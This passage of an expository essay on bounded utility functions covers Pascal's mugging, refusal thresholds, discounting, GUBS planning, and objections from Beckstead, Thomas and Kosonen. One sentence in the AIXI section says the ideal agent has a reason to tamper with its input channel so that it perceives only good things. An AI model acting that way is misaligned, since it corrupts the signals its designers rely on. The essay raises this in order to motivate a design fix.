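The functions that economists most often use for wealth do not have both bounds. They have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that the agent's attitude to gambling a given percentage of its wealth is the same at every level of wealth. The measure is

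R(x) = −x × u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If R is always 1/2, utility is proportional to √x, which has a floor but no ceiling. If R is always 2, utility is −1/x up to a choice of scale. This never rises above zero, but it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The logarithm, with R = 1, has neither bound.

A function bounded both above and below needs low relative risk aversion (R) at low wealth and high relative risk aversion at high wealth, as *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out. For x/(x + k), R is 2x/(x + k), which rises from 0 toward 2. For 1 − e^(−x/k), R is x/k, which rises without limit, and this is why that agent is extremely cautious at 20k. In *Pareto utility*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) looked for a function that works with any probability distribution and arrived at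 a two-parameter family whose relative risk aversion also increases but stays bounded.

Suffering may have no lower limit, unlike wealth, which stops at zero, so a utility function may need to bound losses as well as gains. An agent who cares about good and bad years of life can use x/(x + k) for gains and −a|x|/(|x| + m) for losses. The constant a sets the floor, so if a is 10, the floor is ten times as far below the baseline as the ceiling is above it. Setting m = a × k makes the two curves meet with the same slope, so that small gains and losses count equally.

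### Discounting as a bound

Agents that act over many steps often get a bound from discounting. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and r_max, and a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one today, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total is at most

r_max × (1 + γ + γ^2 + …) = r_max/(1 − γ).

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99 per day, an endless series of perfect days is worth 100. A life of n perfect days is worth 100 × (1 − 0.99^n). This equals 100 × (1 − e^(−n/k)) with k about 99.5 days, so discounting is equivalent to the exponential function for length of life. A mugger's promise of 10^18 happy days is therefore worth less than 100, even if the mugger is certain to keep it.

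Unlike an asymptote, discounting changes the ranking of sure outcomes, because the agent cares when the good days come. At a discount rate of 1% per day, a perfect day 1,000 days from now is worth about 1/23,000 of a perfect day today. Discounting also doesn't help against a mugger who promises a single, unimaginably good day tomorrow, unless daily rewards are also bounded.

### Where in the calculation the bound goes

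An agent who cares about many people could apply a bounded function at several points, but not all of them bound the agent's total utility. If the agent applies the function to each person's welfare and then adds the results, the total is still unbounded, because there may be no limit to the number of people.

Applying the bounded function to the average number of people saved also fails. A 10^(−20) chance of saving 10^30 people saves 10^10 people on average. Putting that average into n/(n + 1,000) gives the gamble a utility of 0.9999999. Kosonen shows that this procedure violates Continuity, since any chance of a St Petersburg gamble, however small, has an infinite expected total and so gets the maximum utility. The agent has to add up the welfare in each possible outcome, apply the bounded function to each total, and then take the average. The gamble then has an expected utility of about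 10^(−20).

### The refusal threshold

Let s be the utility of the status quo, U the ceiling, and B = U − s the most the agent could gain. Someone offers a reward in return for a sacrifice that costs the agent c in utility, and the agent thinks the reward will arrive with probability p. If it arrives, the agent gains at most B. If it does not, the agent loses c. The expected gain is therefore at most

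pB − (1 − p)c,

which is negative whenever p is below c/(B + c). Since c is usually tiny compared with B, this is about c/B. Below that probability the agent refuses, whatever the reward.

For example, suppose the status quo has a utility of 0.5, the ceiling is 1, and handing over a wallet lowers utility by 10^(−8). Then B is 0.5 and the threshold is 2 × 10^(−8), or one in 50 million. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 10^(−16) chance of keeping his promise, which is 200 million times smaller than the threshold, so he should refuse however large the promised payoff is.

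The table gives the approximate lowest probability at which the agent accepts, for promises of different sizes. The agent starts with nothing, k is one million happy days, and paying lowers its utility by a millionth of a unit, which is roughly the value of one day.

| Days promised | x/k (no bound) | min(x, k)/k | 1 − e^(−x/k) | x/(x + k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 999 |
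| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 632,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The bounded functions disagree noticeably only when the promise is of about the same size as k.

The three functions also differ in how the threshold changes as the agent's own payoff grows. If the agent already has x days, the threshold for giving up one of them is 1/(k − x) with the hard cap (for x below k), about 1/k with the exponential function, and about 1/(x + k) with the ratio. As x grows, a mugger therefore finds it harder to win a day from an agent with the hard cap, and about as hard as before with the exponential function. It gets easier with the ratio, because the value of one more day shrinks faster than the distance to the ceiling.

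A bounded agent will still pay the mugger something because, as Kosonen notes, even a tiny chance of reaching the upper bound has some value. With B = 0.5 and a probability of 10^(−16), that chance is worth at most 5 × 10^(−17). If the wallet holds $5 and the utility lost is proportional to the amount paid, the agent would pay up to 2.5 millionths of a cent. Kosonen adds that a mugger who keeps coming back might still take everything. At this price, he would need 200 million visits to collect $5.

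The formula for threats is similar. If L is the floor, the agent can lose at most A = s − L, so it refuses to give up c to remove a danger with a probability below c/A. A bound low enough to make the agent refuse every mugger therefore also limits what it will give up to prevent real but improbable disasters. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, calculated the largest share of utility that an expected utility maximizer can give up to prevent a catastrophe, and found that it falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. In the example with a floor of 0, a one-in-a-million danger justifies giving up at most a millionth of the agent's current utility.

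### Reading the bound from refusals

A bound can also be inferred from the gambles an agent would refuse. If an expected utility maximizer would refuse to pay $5 for a 10^(−100) chance of any outcome, however good, then no outcome can be better than the status quo by more than about 10^100 times what the $5 is worth to the agent. If it would also refuse to pay $5 to remove a 10^(−100) chance of any outcome, however bad, then its utility has a lower bound too. One can find the upper bound by imagining the best possible outcome and lowering its probability until the chance is no longer worth $5.

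Such an answer is only as reliable as the thought experiment behind it. A person who walks away from an actual mugger may disbelieve him, and may think that larger claims deserve even smaller probabilities. The test therefore has to stipulate the probability, but few people have reliable intuitions about a probability of 10^(−100). The inference also assumes that the person maximizes expected utility. Someone who ignores all sufficiently small probabilities would refuse the same offers even if their utility function were unbounded.

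We can tell these two people apart by varying the cost. For a bounded agent, the threshold is proportional to the cost, as long as the cost is small compared with the agent's wealth. If the agent stops paying $5 at 2 × 10^(−8), it should stop paying $500 at about 2 × 10^(−6), and it should pay one cent at any probability above 4 × 10^(−11) if the reward is good enough. Someone who uses the same cutoff for a cent and for $500 is not maximizing the expectation of a bounded utility function.

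Ordinary financial choices reveal much less about the bound. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* considers only realistic levels of wealth and finds that constant relative risk aversion outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 leads to choices that hardly anyone would make. This suggests that people's utility is close to the logarithm of wealth, which is unbounded. But a function that follows the logarithm up to the total wealth of the world and then levels off would assign the same utility to every sure amount anyone could own. Ordinary financial choices therefore tell us about the slope of the utility function near the status quo, but not how high its upper bound is.

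### Other grounds for a particular bound

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that utility should be bounded because avoiding the St Petersburg paradox requires it. Arrow and Priebsch later described the alternative of excluding gambles with infinite expected utility. At a minimum, this would mean excluding "fat-tailed" distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. These distributions are popular in models of climate change. In *Expected Utility and Catastrophic Risk*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues worked out the conditions a utility function must meet for expected utility to stay finite under such distributions.

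Ensuring that expected utilities converge is a good reason to bound a utility function, but it doesn't determine where to set the bound. If the best outcome is a googolplex times as valuable as $5, every expected utility is finite, but the agent will still pay $5 for a chance of that outcome slightly better than one in a googolplex. Convergence also doesn't always require a bound. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) notes that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function is enough to make expected utility converge in the original St Petersburg game.

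If people can have enough of everything they value, the bound would be the utility they reach at that point. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* supports this idea by introspection. When its author imagines a utopia, each improvement seems to bring it closer to an optimum, whereas someone who valued only paper clips could always improve a utopia by adding more. A commenter wondered whether this intuition merely reflects how people get used to pleasure, and whether it overlooks ways for things to get worse without limit. Introspection is also difficult for goods nobody has tried. The economist Robert Aumann suggested in 1977 that a prize could be an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery or doing research that might have spectacular results. It is hard to know in advance how much of such an activity would be enough.

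A finite lifespan could also set the bound. If a body can feel only so much pleasure at once, and lives only so long, its total pleasure has a maximum. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the maximum would change if an upgrade tripled the agent's capacity for pleasure or extended its life. Dagobert Brito appealed to limited time in 1975 to explain why the St Petersburg game has a finite value. Tyler Cowen and Jack High replied that the game could offer extra time as well as money. If a prize can include more years, a limit on how much someone can enjoy in 80 years does not bound their utility.

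Basing the bound on limited resources has the same weakness. A limit on how many lives the accessible universe can support comes from a physical theory, and the agent should have some doubt about that theory. Kosonen argues that a theory of choice has to cover infinite or arbitrarily large populations, even if they are very improbable.

Suppose current physics allows at most 10^50 lives, and the agent is 99% confident that current physics is right. A mugger who promises 10^100 lives can keep his promise only if current physics is wrong. This might make his promise 100 times less probable, but the payoff is 10^50 times the supposed maximum. Under a universal prior, de Blanc's theorem applies however confident the agent is in current physics, because every computable alternative has a nonzero probability.

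Even if we knew the physical limit on payoffs for certain, setting the bound there would not help much. If the maximum were 10^50 lives, an agent who valued each life equally would let one person die for any chance above 10^(−50) of saving all the others. To avoid such choices, the agent needs a utility function that levels off far below the physical limit. Deciding where it should level off requires a judgment about how to trade probabilities against payoffs, which cannot be derived from physics.

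### A version of AIXI with bounded utility

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, adds up rewards that it reads from its own perceptions. This gives it a reason to tamper with its input channel so that it perceives only good things. One proposed variant assigns utility to everything that happens in the world, whether or not the agent perceives it. If q is the program that generates the world and y is the agent's sequence of actions, the variant chooses its actions to maximize

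Σ 2^(−length of q) × u(q, y),

where the sum runs over all programs that fit the agent's observations so far. The weights add up to at most 1, so the sum converges if u is bounded. The proposal simply assumes that it is.

If the agent can live forever, a bound makes every plan's expected utility finite but does not guarantee that there is a best plan. Suppose a machine gives the agent a utility of 1 − 1/n if it first presses a button on day n, and zero if it never does. No plan is best, because whichever day the agent chooses, pressing a day later would give more utility. The variant excludes such cases by adding a continuity condition, which requires that if a series of action sequences matches some sequence y for longer and longer, their utilities approach the utility of y. The button example violates this condition because plans that press later and later match the plan of never pressing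 for longer and longer, but their utilities approach 1 instead of 0. Without the condition, the agent can still pick a plan whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the highest value that plans can approach.

### Planning with unavoidable dead ends

Infinite expectations also occur in everyday planning problems. In a stochastic shortest path problem, an agent incurs a cost for every action until it reaches a goal, and the standard aim is to minimize the expected total cost. A dead end is a state from which the agent can never reach the goal, so an agent that enters one accumulates costs forever. If every plan has some chance of leading to a dead end, every plan has an infinite expected cost.

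Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, give the example of a traveller at home who has to reach the airport before 11 pm. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998, and doing nothing always fails. Since every option might fail, the standard criterion cannot rank leaving now above staying at home. Some planners instead maximize the probability of success and use cost only to break ties, so they always choose leaving now, however valuable the two extra hours at home are.

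In 2017, Freire and Delgado introduced a compromise called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics). A history with total cost C has utility u(C) + K if it reaches the goal and u(C) if it does not. The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between Umin and Umax. In *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (2019), Freire, Delgado and Reis state the further condition that K is greater than Umax − Umin. Any history that reaches the goal, whatever its cost, then has higher utility than any that does not.

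The agent may still accept a slightly lower chance of success in order to save costs, and the bound limits how much lower. Write R for Umax − Umin, and suppose that unlimited cost has utility Umin. A plan that succeeds with probability P has an expected utility of at least Umin + PK and at most Umin + P(K + R). A plan with a lower probability P′ can therefore be better only if

P′/P > K/(K + R).

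For the traveller, P′/P is 0.998/0.999, or 998/999. If K is at least 998 times R, the traveller leaves now whatever the costs. For smaller K, the costs matter. Freire and colleagues study the case u(C) = e^(λC) with negative λ, so each unit of cost multiplies u by the same factor, much as a discount factor does. Suppose λ is −0.1, leaving now costs 3 units and leaving later costs 1. The traveller then leaves later if K is below about 163.

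Crispino and colleagues explain that a designer can use K to set a guarantee before seeing any particular problem. The plan that GUBS selects will have at least α times the success probability of any alternative, where α is a fraction the designer chooses. If α is above zero, the traveller never stays at home. Crispino and colleagues know of only one other criterion that can give this guarantee for every α between 0 and 1.

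As a side effect, the best action depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred. As the total cost grows, u approaches its floor and further costs hardly lower it, while reaching the goal is still worth K. With K = 100, a traveller who has incurred no cost leaves later, but one who has already incurred 5 units leaves now. Freire and colleagues prove that beyond a certain total cost, the best plan always maximizes the probability of success, with cost used only to break ties.

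## Objections to bounded utility, and the replies

Near the floor of a bounded utility function, further losses barely lower utility. This matters little when the loss is a traveller's wasted time, but it seems much worse when the loss is suffering. The function also flattens near its ceiling, where more years of happiness or more lives saved barely raise utility. Most objections to bounded utility start from this flattening. Choosing a different function can limit some of them to cases too extreme to arise in practice, but others apply to every timid view, including those that do not maximize expected utility.

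### A coin flip near the ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas compare two prospects that depend on the toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 2 hours of misery |

Suppose 10^10 happy years bring a life very close to the ceiling. The extra years in B then add almost nothing, while a second hour of misery noticeably worsens an ordinary life, so the agent chooses A. Both probabilities are one half, so the agent cannot defend this caution as a sensible way to treat tiny probabilities.

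Whether an agent chooses A depends on its utility function. Let k be a million years, and suppose small losses reduce utility by 1/k per year. An hour is about 1/8,766 of a year, so the second hour of misery reduces utility by about 1.1 × 10^(−10). Since heads and tails are equally likely, the agent chooses B only if the longer life adds more utility than that.

| Utility function | Utility the longer life adds | Choice |
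|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x/k) | e^(−10,000), or about 10^(−4,343) | A |
| x/(x + k) | about 10^(−4) | B |

The agent with utility function x/(x + k) would accept up to about 100 extra years of misery on tails. Two functions with the same ceiling and slope at zero therefore lead to opposite choices, because one approaches the ceiling much faster.

A utility function that approaches its bound more slowly has the same problem, but at larger prizes. The agent starts refusing the extra hour when the smaller prize passes about 23 million years with 1 − e^(−x/k), and about 9 × 10^15 years with x/(x + k). Every bounded function has such a point, because the remaining distance to the bound eventually falls below the utility lost by spending an hour. Raising k moves the point to larger prizes, but it also lowers the utility of the wallet, so the agent will hand it over for a smaller chance of a vast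 reward.

One could also reply that a life this long might become tedious, as Bernard Williams argued about immortality. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, and the reply would not apply to other goods anyway. In Kosonen's version, heads brings either a large number of happy lives or a much larger number, and tails gives either one person or two people a headache. Adding more lives does not make any of them tedious for the person living it.

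An agent who follows Buchak's theory could offset the caution with a risk function that gives extra weight to good outcomes. But the agent would then take foolish risks in ordinary choices.

### Vast suffering near the floor

A lower bound creates the corresponding problem for bad outcomes, for example if the suffering of 10^10 people for a year already brings the world's utility very close to that bound.

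| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 people suffer for a year | One person has an enjoyable day |
| B | 10^80 people suffer for a year | One person has two enjoyable days |

The agent chooses B, risking that vastly more people will suffer in exchange for one person's second pleasant day. In Kosonen's example, the compensation is a lollipop.

This is harder to accept than caution about happy years. A utilitarian counts each further year of suffering equally, and a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to people who are badly off, may give more weight to further suffering within one life. The agent could say that its bound reflects an attitude to risk, and that 10^80 years of suffering are 10^70 times as bad as 10^10, but it would still choose B.

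The best reply is to put the floor much further from the baseline than the ceiling is. If losses have utility −a|x|/(|x| + ak), the floor is at −a, and after a very large loss the remaining distance to it is about a²k/|x|. If a is a thousand times larger, it therefore takes a million times as much suffering before the agent chooses the pleasant day. But the agent also has a thousand times as much to lose, so it will hand over its wallet to remove dangers that are a thousand times less probable. Removing the floor would end the risk-seeking, but a mugger could then always find a threat bad enough to make the agent hand over its wallet.

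These two problems are more serious for some utility functions than for others, and not every timid view has them in this form. For example, an agent who ignores only very small probabilities can evaluate a coin flip in the ordinary way.

### The raffle

A defender of timidity might say that a slight fall in the probability of an enormous payoff is a serious loss, because so much is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle in which no payoff falls by more than one life at a time.

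A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, in which case a mechanism saves 1,000 lives. On some timid view, this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. A modified mechanism saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% failure rate, and saves only 999 when it fails. This looks like a clear improvement. The next version has the same failure rate and saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the last ticket is better than the first, and the timid view is wrong.

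A timid agent must therefore reject one of the changes. For an agent with utility n/(n + 10), it is the sixth.

| Changes made | Lives saved if it works (9.9%) | Lives saved if it fails (0.1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.099009901 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 999 | 0.099891188 |
| 5 | 10^8 | 995 | 0.099990040 |
| 6 | 10^9 | 994 | 0.099990039 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,003 | 0 | 0.099000000 |

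After five changes, this agent would refuse any increase in the other payoff if it meant one fewer life in the failure case, even though the other payoff is 99 times as likely. The constant 10 is unrealistically small, but the same thing happens with a larger constant in a raffle that starts with about 100 times that many lives.

The defender can reply that repeating the whole raffle would lead, like the devil's trades, to almost certain failure, so an agent who wants to avoid recklessness must stop somewhere. This is correct, but it doesn't make the stopping point any easier to justify, because one raffle only lowers the chance of saving anyone from 10% to 9.9%, which is hardly reckless. The argument doesn't assume a particular utility function, or even expected utility theory, so every timid view has to reject a change like this in some raffle.

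### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Another general objection resembles a well-known argument in population ethics. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit criticized the view that a world's value is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, because it implies that whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson extends the argument to views that reject recklessness. If an agent applies a bounded function to all the good in the world, then the more good there has already been, the closer the world is to the ceiling and the less value further good can add. Beckstead and Thomas find it deeply implausible that greatly improving the lives of the billion or so people in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because things had gone well in other galaxies.

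Part of this worry is misplaced. If a good past shrinks the utility of helping the poor, it also shrinks the utility of everything else one could do with the money. As long as more good always has higher utility, adding the same past to two outcomes that are certain to occur if chosen never changes which is better, whereas on the average view it can.

The problem arises when the agent faces risky choices. If its utility function is x/(x + k), a past containing W happy lives affects its choices exactly as raising k to k + W would. Suppose k is 10 billion lives, and the agent can either secure 10 billion future happy lives for certain or take a 60% chance of 20 billion.

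| Happy lives in the past | k + W | Score of the sure option | Score of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 30 billion | 10/40 = 0.250 | 0.6 × 20/50 = 0.240 |
| 50 billion | 60 billion | 10/70 = 0.143 | 0.6 × 20/80 = 0.150 |

The right choice thus depends on how many of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had happy lives, and the agent has a reason to consult historians before deciding. But the choice depends on this number only because the stakes are comparable to k + W. When the stakes are far smaller, the agent is close to risk-neutral on either estimate, and the number could change the choice only if the options were almost equally good.

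An agent with the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−x/k), however, ranks its options the same way whatever the past was like. Since e^(−(W + x)/k) equals e^(−W/k) × e^(−x/k), a known past multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor. The ranking also stays the same when the past is uncertain, provided that the past is statistically independent of what the options yield. But this function has a ceiling and no floor. Among continuous increasing functions, only linear and exponential ones keep the ranking independent of the past, so no function with both a floor and a ceiling can do so.

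Even the exponential function fails when distant events are correlated with the results of a choice. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid view has cases with the structure below. The numbers are for an agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−n/k), where n is the number of people helped and k is one million.

| | State 1 (probability 1/2) | State 2 (one in 2 trillion) | Any other state |
|---|---|---|---|
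| People helped far away, whatever you do | 28 million | 0 | 0 |
| People you help with the large rescue | 2.8 × 10^19 | 0 | 0 |
| People you help with the small rescue | 0 | 28 million | 0 |

The large rescue helps a trillion times as many people as the small one and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. But in state 1, helping the people far away has brought utility within about 7 × 10^(−13) of the ceiling, so an even chance of the large rescue adds at most 3.5 × 10^(−13) to expected utility. In state 2, the small rescue raises utility from zero to almost 1, which adds about 5 × 10^(−13), so the agent chooses the small rescue. If nobody far away had needed help, the agent would have chosen the large one.

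### Counting only the difference one makes

An agent might try to leave Egypt out of the calculation by applying its bounded function only to the difference its action makes compared with doing nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines people who are risk-averse about how much good they themselves do. In one of its examples of what goes wrong, a fair coin determines how good the world will be.

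| | Goodness on heads | Goodness on tails | Difference made on heads | Difference made on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

Both options give an even chance of 10, but otherwise A gives 20 and B gives 20 + x, so for any positive x, B is better for the world by stochastic dominance. But B might make no difference, so an agent who dislikes that risk chooses A if x is small enough. A bound can make this much worse. If the agent applies d/(d + 10) to the difference d, A scores 0.5. B scores less than 0.5, because it has only an even chance of making a difference and the formula always gives less than 1. The agent therefore chooses A however large x is.

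Such agents can also do worse by their own standards when each chooses separately. Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain, with a side effect as bad as losing a tenth of a life, or take an even chance of saving four. The gambles are linked so that exactly one would succeed. With the same function, the safe option has an expected utility of 0.160 and the gamble 0.143, so both choose the safe option and together do as much good as saving 3.8 lives. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives for certain.

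The method also needs a clear definition of doing nothing. The agent could avoid this requirement by comparing its options directly with each other, but Greaves and colleagues note that risk aversion about the differences between options leads to cyclic preferences. This can happen with three options and three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 20 | 30 |
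| Y | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Z | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Y's payoff is 10 higher than X's in two states and 20 lower in the third. If a payoff difference d is valued at d/(|d| + 10), the two advantages of 10 add up to 1 and the disadvantage of 20 subtracts only 2/3, so the agent prefers Y to X. For the same reason it prefers Z to Y and X to Z, although all three options offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

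These problems arise because the agent subtracts before applying the bound. If it instead applies the bounded function to the whole world and then subtracts the utility of doing nothing, every option's expected utility falls by the same amount. Its choices are then consistent, but they are the same as they would be without the subtraction, and they again depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

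Wilkinson counts this dependence on remote events among the drawbacks that make recklessness look plausible by comparison. It is a real drawback in principle, but for independent backgrounds it seldom affects a choice unless the stakes are enormous. Giving up stochastic dominance to avoid it would be worse.

### Long shots return

Beckstead and Thomas describe a case called Lingering Doubt in which a bound on utility lets an improbable scenario control a choice, which is what people often adopt a bound to prevent. The inhabitants of a utopia have good evidence that life was always as good as it is now, but their historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the records were falsified.

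If the official history is true, the world's utility is already close to its upper bound, so helping everyone adds very little. Even a small benefit adds much more if the official history is false, because utility is then further below the bound. Suppose the total well-being so far is 30k on the official history and k on the conspiracy theory, which has a probability of one in a million. With the utility function 1 − e^(−x/k), a small benefit adds e^29 (about 4 trillion) times as much utility if the conspiracy theory is true. The agent would therefore rather help 3,000 people if the conspiracy theory is true than 10 billion people if the official history is true.

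The refusal threshold c/B gives no protection here, because it is low when the agent loses little utility, and the agent loses almost none by giving up a benefit for 10 billion people.

With x/(x + k), the benefit counts only about 240 times as much in the worse world, so this agent sensibly helps everyone. The official history would have to include about 4 million k of well-being to distort its choice as badly. The exponential function performs best when the past is independent of which policy works, and worst in this case, where the past determines it.

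Kosonen gives a similar example in which the past is more likely to have been great than mediocre. One option creates many happy lives if the past was great, and the other creates a few if it was mediocre. An agent with bounded utility may choose the second option, even though its payoff is both smaller and less likely.

A defender can compare this to insurance. People pay for help in unlikely situations where they would need it more, and diminishing marginal utility explains why that makes sense. But the comparison is weak, because the people in Lingering Doubt need the benefit equally in both cases, which differ only in the lives of people long dead.

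### Better for someone and worse for no one

Kosonen raises a problem for people who combine a bounded utility function with total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. They rank prospects by the expected value of f(W), where W is total well-being and f is bounded. This combination violates the ex ante Pareto principle, on which one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* takes a person's prospects to be their expected welfare.

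On that reading, a single person is enough to show the conflict. Let f(W) = W/(W + 1), and suppose Alice can have either a well-being of 1 for certain or an even chance of 1.6 or 0.5. The gamble is better for her because it gives her an expected well-being of 1.05. But its expected social utility is about 0.474, which is lower than the safe option's 0.5.

One might answer that the evaluation of Alice's own prospects should allow for her aversion to risk, so that she and society use the same curve. They then agree as long as she is the only person. Kosonen makes them disagree by adding other people whom the choice does not affect.

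| | Heads | Tails | Expected social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Alice 3, others 100 in total | Alice 0.5, others 0 | 0.662 |
| Safe | Alice 1, others 100 in total | Alice 1, others 0 | 0.745 |

The risky option is worth about 0.54 on Alice's own curve and the safe one 0.5, so the risky option is better for her. It makes no difference to anyone else, but society ranks it lower because her possible gain comes when the others are doing so well that it hardly raises f, while her possible loss comes when the others add nothing to the total.

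Changing Alice's attitude to risk does not help either. Suppose she faces an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount of well-being. If society ranked this gamble at least as high as the status quo at every level of total well-being, each equal step up in the total would add at least as much social utility as the last, so f would have no upper bound. If society always ranked the status quo at least as high, f would have no lower bound. If f has both bounds, society must therefore strictly prefer the gamble at some totals and the status quo at others. Alice's ranking does not depend on how well other people are doing, so society disagrees with her at some total.

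This result applies to fewer people than the raffle does. It does not affect someone whose utility function represents only personal preferences or who already rejects the Pareto principle. The conflict would also not arise if the number of possible people had a known limit and society added up their bounded utilities, but the bound on the total would then be so high that the agent would still pay muggers. The result is a considerable problem for utilitarians, because they often use the Pareto principle against egalitarians and prioritarians. Kosonen adds that discounting small probabilities also violates the principle, so the result gives no reason to prefer discounting to a bound.

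### Not knowing which function is right

An agent might accept all these drawbacks and still be unsure that its utility function should be bounded. Under the approach to moral uncertainty based on Harsanyi's theorem, any confidence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless, and being almost certain of the bound helps surprisingly little. Suppose the agent gives 99.9% of the weight to the bounded function n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of people saved, and 0.1% to the unbounded function n/1,000, which has the same slope at zero. If the agent were certain of the bound, no promise could persuade it to give up one sure rescue for a 10^(−16) chance of a larger one. With the mixture, a promise to save about 10^19 people is enough. An agent certain that all lives count equally would need a promise of about 10^16, so 99.9% confidence in the bound only makes the mugger promise a thousand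 times more.

The same thing can happen when every candidate is bounded and only the height of the ceiling is uncertain. Suppose each life counts for 1 up to a ceiling, and the ceiling is 2^n with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The average of these functions is

u(x) = Σ min(x, 2^n)/2^n.

For a payoff of 2^m, each of the first m terms is 1 and the rest add up to 1, so the total is m + 1. Each doubling of the payoff adds 1 to the total, which therefore has no upper limit. The agent is as reckless as one with a logarithmic utility function, even though it is certain that its utility should have a ceiling.

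Rescaling each candidate to run from 0 to 1 before averaging would keep the average below 1. But this treats reaching the ceiling as equally important on every candidate, so a single life matters far less on candidates with high ceilings. An unbounded theory cannot be rescaled this way unless the agent first caps it, and the agent is then no longer using the original theory.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that their argument from Harsanyi's theorem does not need a common scale of moral value. One could avoid its conclusion by denying, as Brian Weatherson might, that any interesting rules govern how moral uncertainty should shape preferences. The argument for recklessness also fails if comparisons between theories make no sense, in which case the agent may have to leave many options unranked. Following the most probable theory preserves the bound as long as that theory is bounded, but if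 there are only two candidates, a drop in confidence in the bounded theory from 51% to 49% is enough to make the agent reckless.

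## Keeping utility unbounded and discounting small probabilities instead

An agent who doubts that utility has a ceiling can keep an unbounded utility function and discount small probabilities instead. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St Petersburg game, suggested in a letter of 1714 that people treat very improbable outcomes as impossible when making a choice. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (in 2014) and Bradley Monton (in 2019) revived the idea. Smith holds that a rational agent may ignore small probabilities, and Monton that it should. Unlike a leverage penalty, the rule excludes these probabilities from the calculation without changing the agent's beliefs.

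In the simplest version, the agent picks a threshold probability and ignores every outcome less likely than that. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, then maximizes expected utility as usual. Kosonen collects some proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which sensible people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can differ. For someone who values each additional ducat equally, however many they have, each St Petersburg prize above the threshold adds one ducat to the value of a ticket, so the ticket is worth about 13 ducats with Buffon's threshold, 17 with Condorcet's and 50 with Monton's.

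Bostrom's Pascal assigned a probability of 10^(−16) to the mugger keeping his promise. This is below Monton's threshold, so Pascal would ignore it and keep his wallet. If he had assigned 10^(−15) instead, he would have handed over everything he owned for a large enough promised payoff. Whatever the threshold, the agent is as reckless as before when the probability is just above it. Kosonen doubts that any threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles and no others, though making it vague might help a little.

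### Outcomes and how to count them

What an agent should choose under a rule that ignores outcomes below a probability threshold depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that the threshold is one in a billion and that the devil offers a happy year for certain. The year has probability 1 if the agent counts it as a single outcome. But it could go in a trillion slightly different ways, each with a chance of one in a trillion, and an agent who lists these separately would ignore them all.

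Merging outcomes that have equal utility removes some of this arbitrariness. But merging them doesn't help if the devil draws a number at random between 0 and 1 and grants that many years. Each exact number has probability zero, so the agent ignores every outcome, however low its threshold, and has nothing left to average.

The rule also assigns no value to some obvious improvements. A free ticket with a below-threshold chance of a million dollars scores the same as no ticket, although it can only help. Kosonen shows that using the ignored outcomes to break ties is not enough to fix this. In the example below, the threshold is an unrealistically high 3%, and utility equals dollars.

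| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is better in the second column. But the chance of $100 is only 1% with A and 2% with B, so the agent drops it from both. That leaves A with a 50/99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and B with a 49/98 chance, worth $5. The two aren't tied, so the tie-breaker doesn't apply and the agent chooses A.

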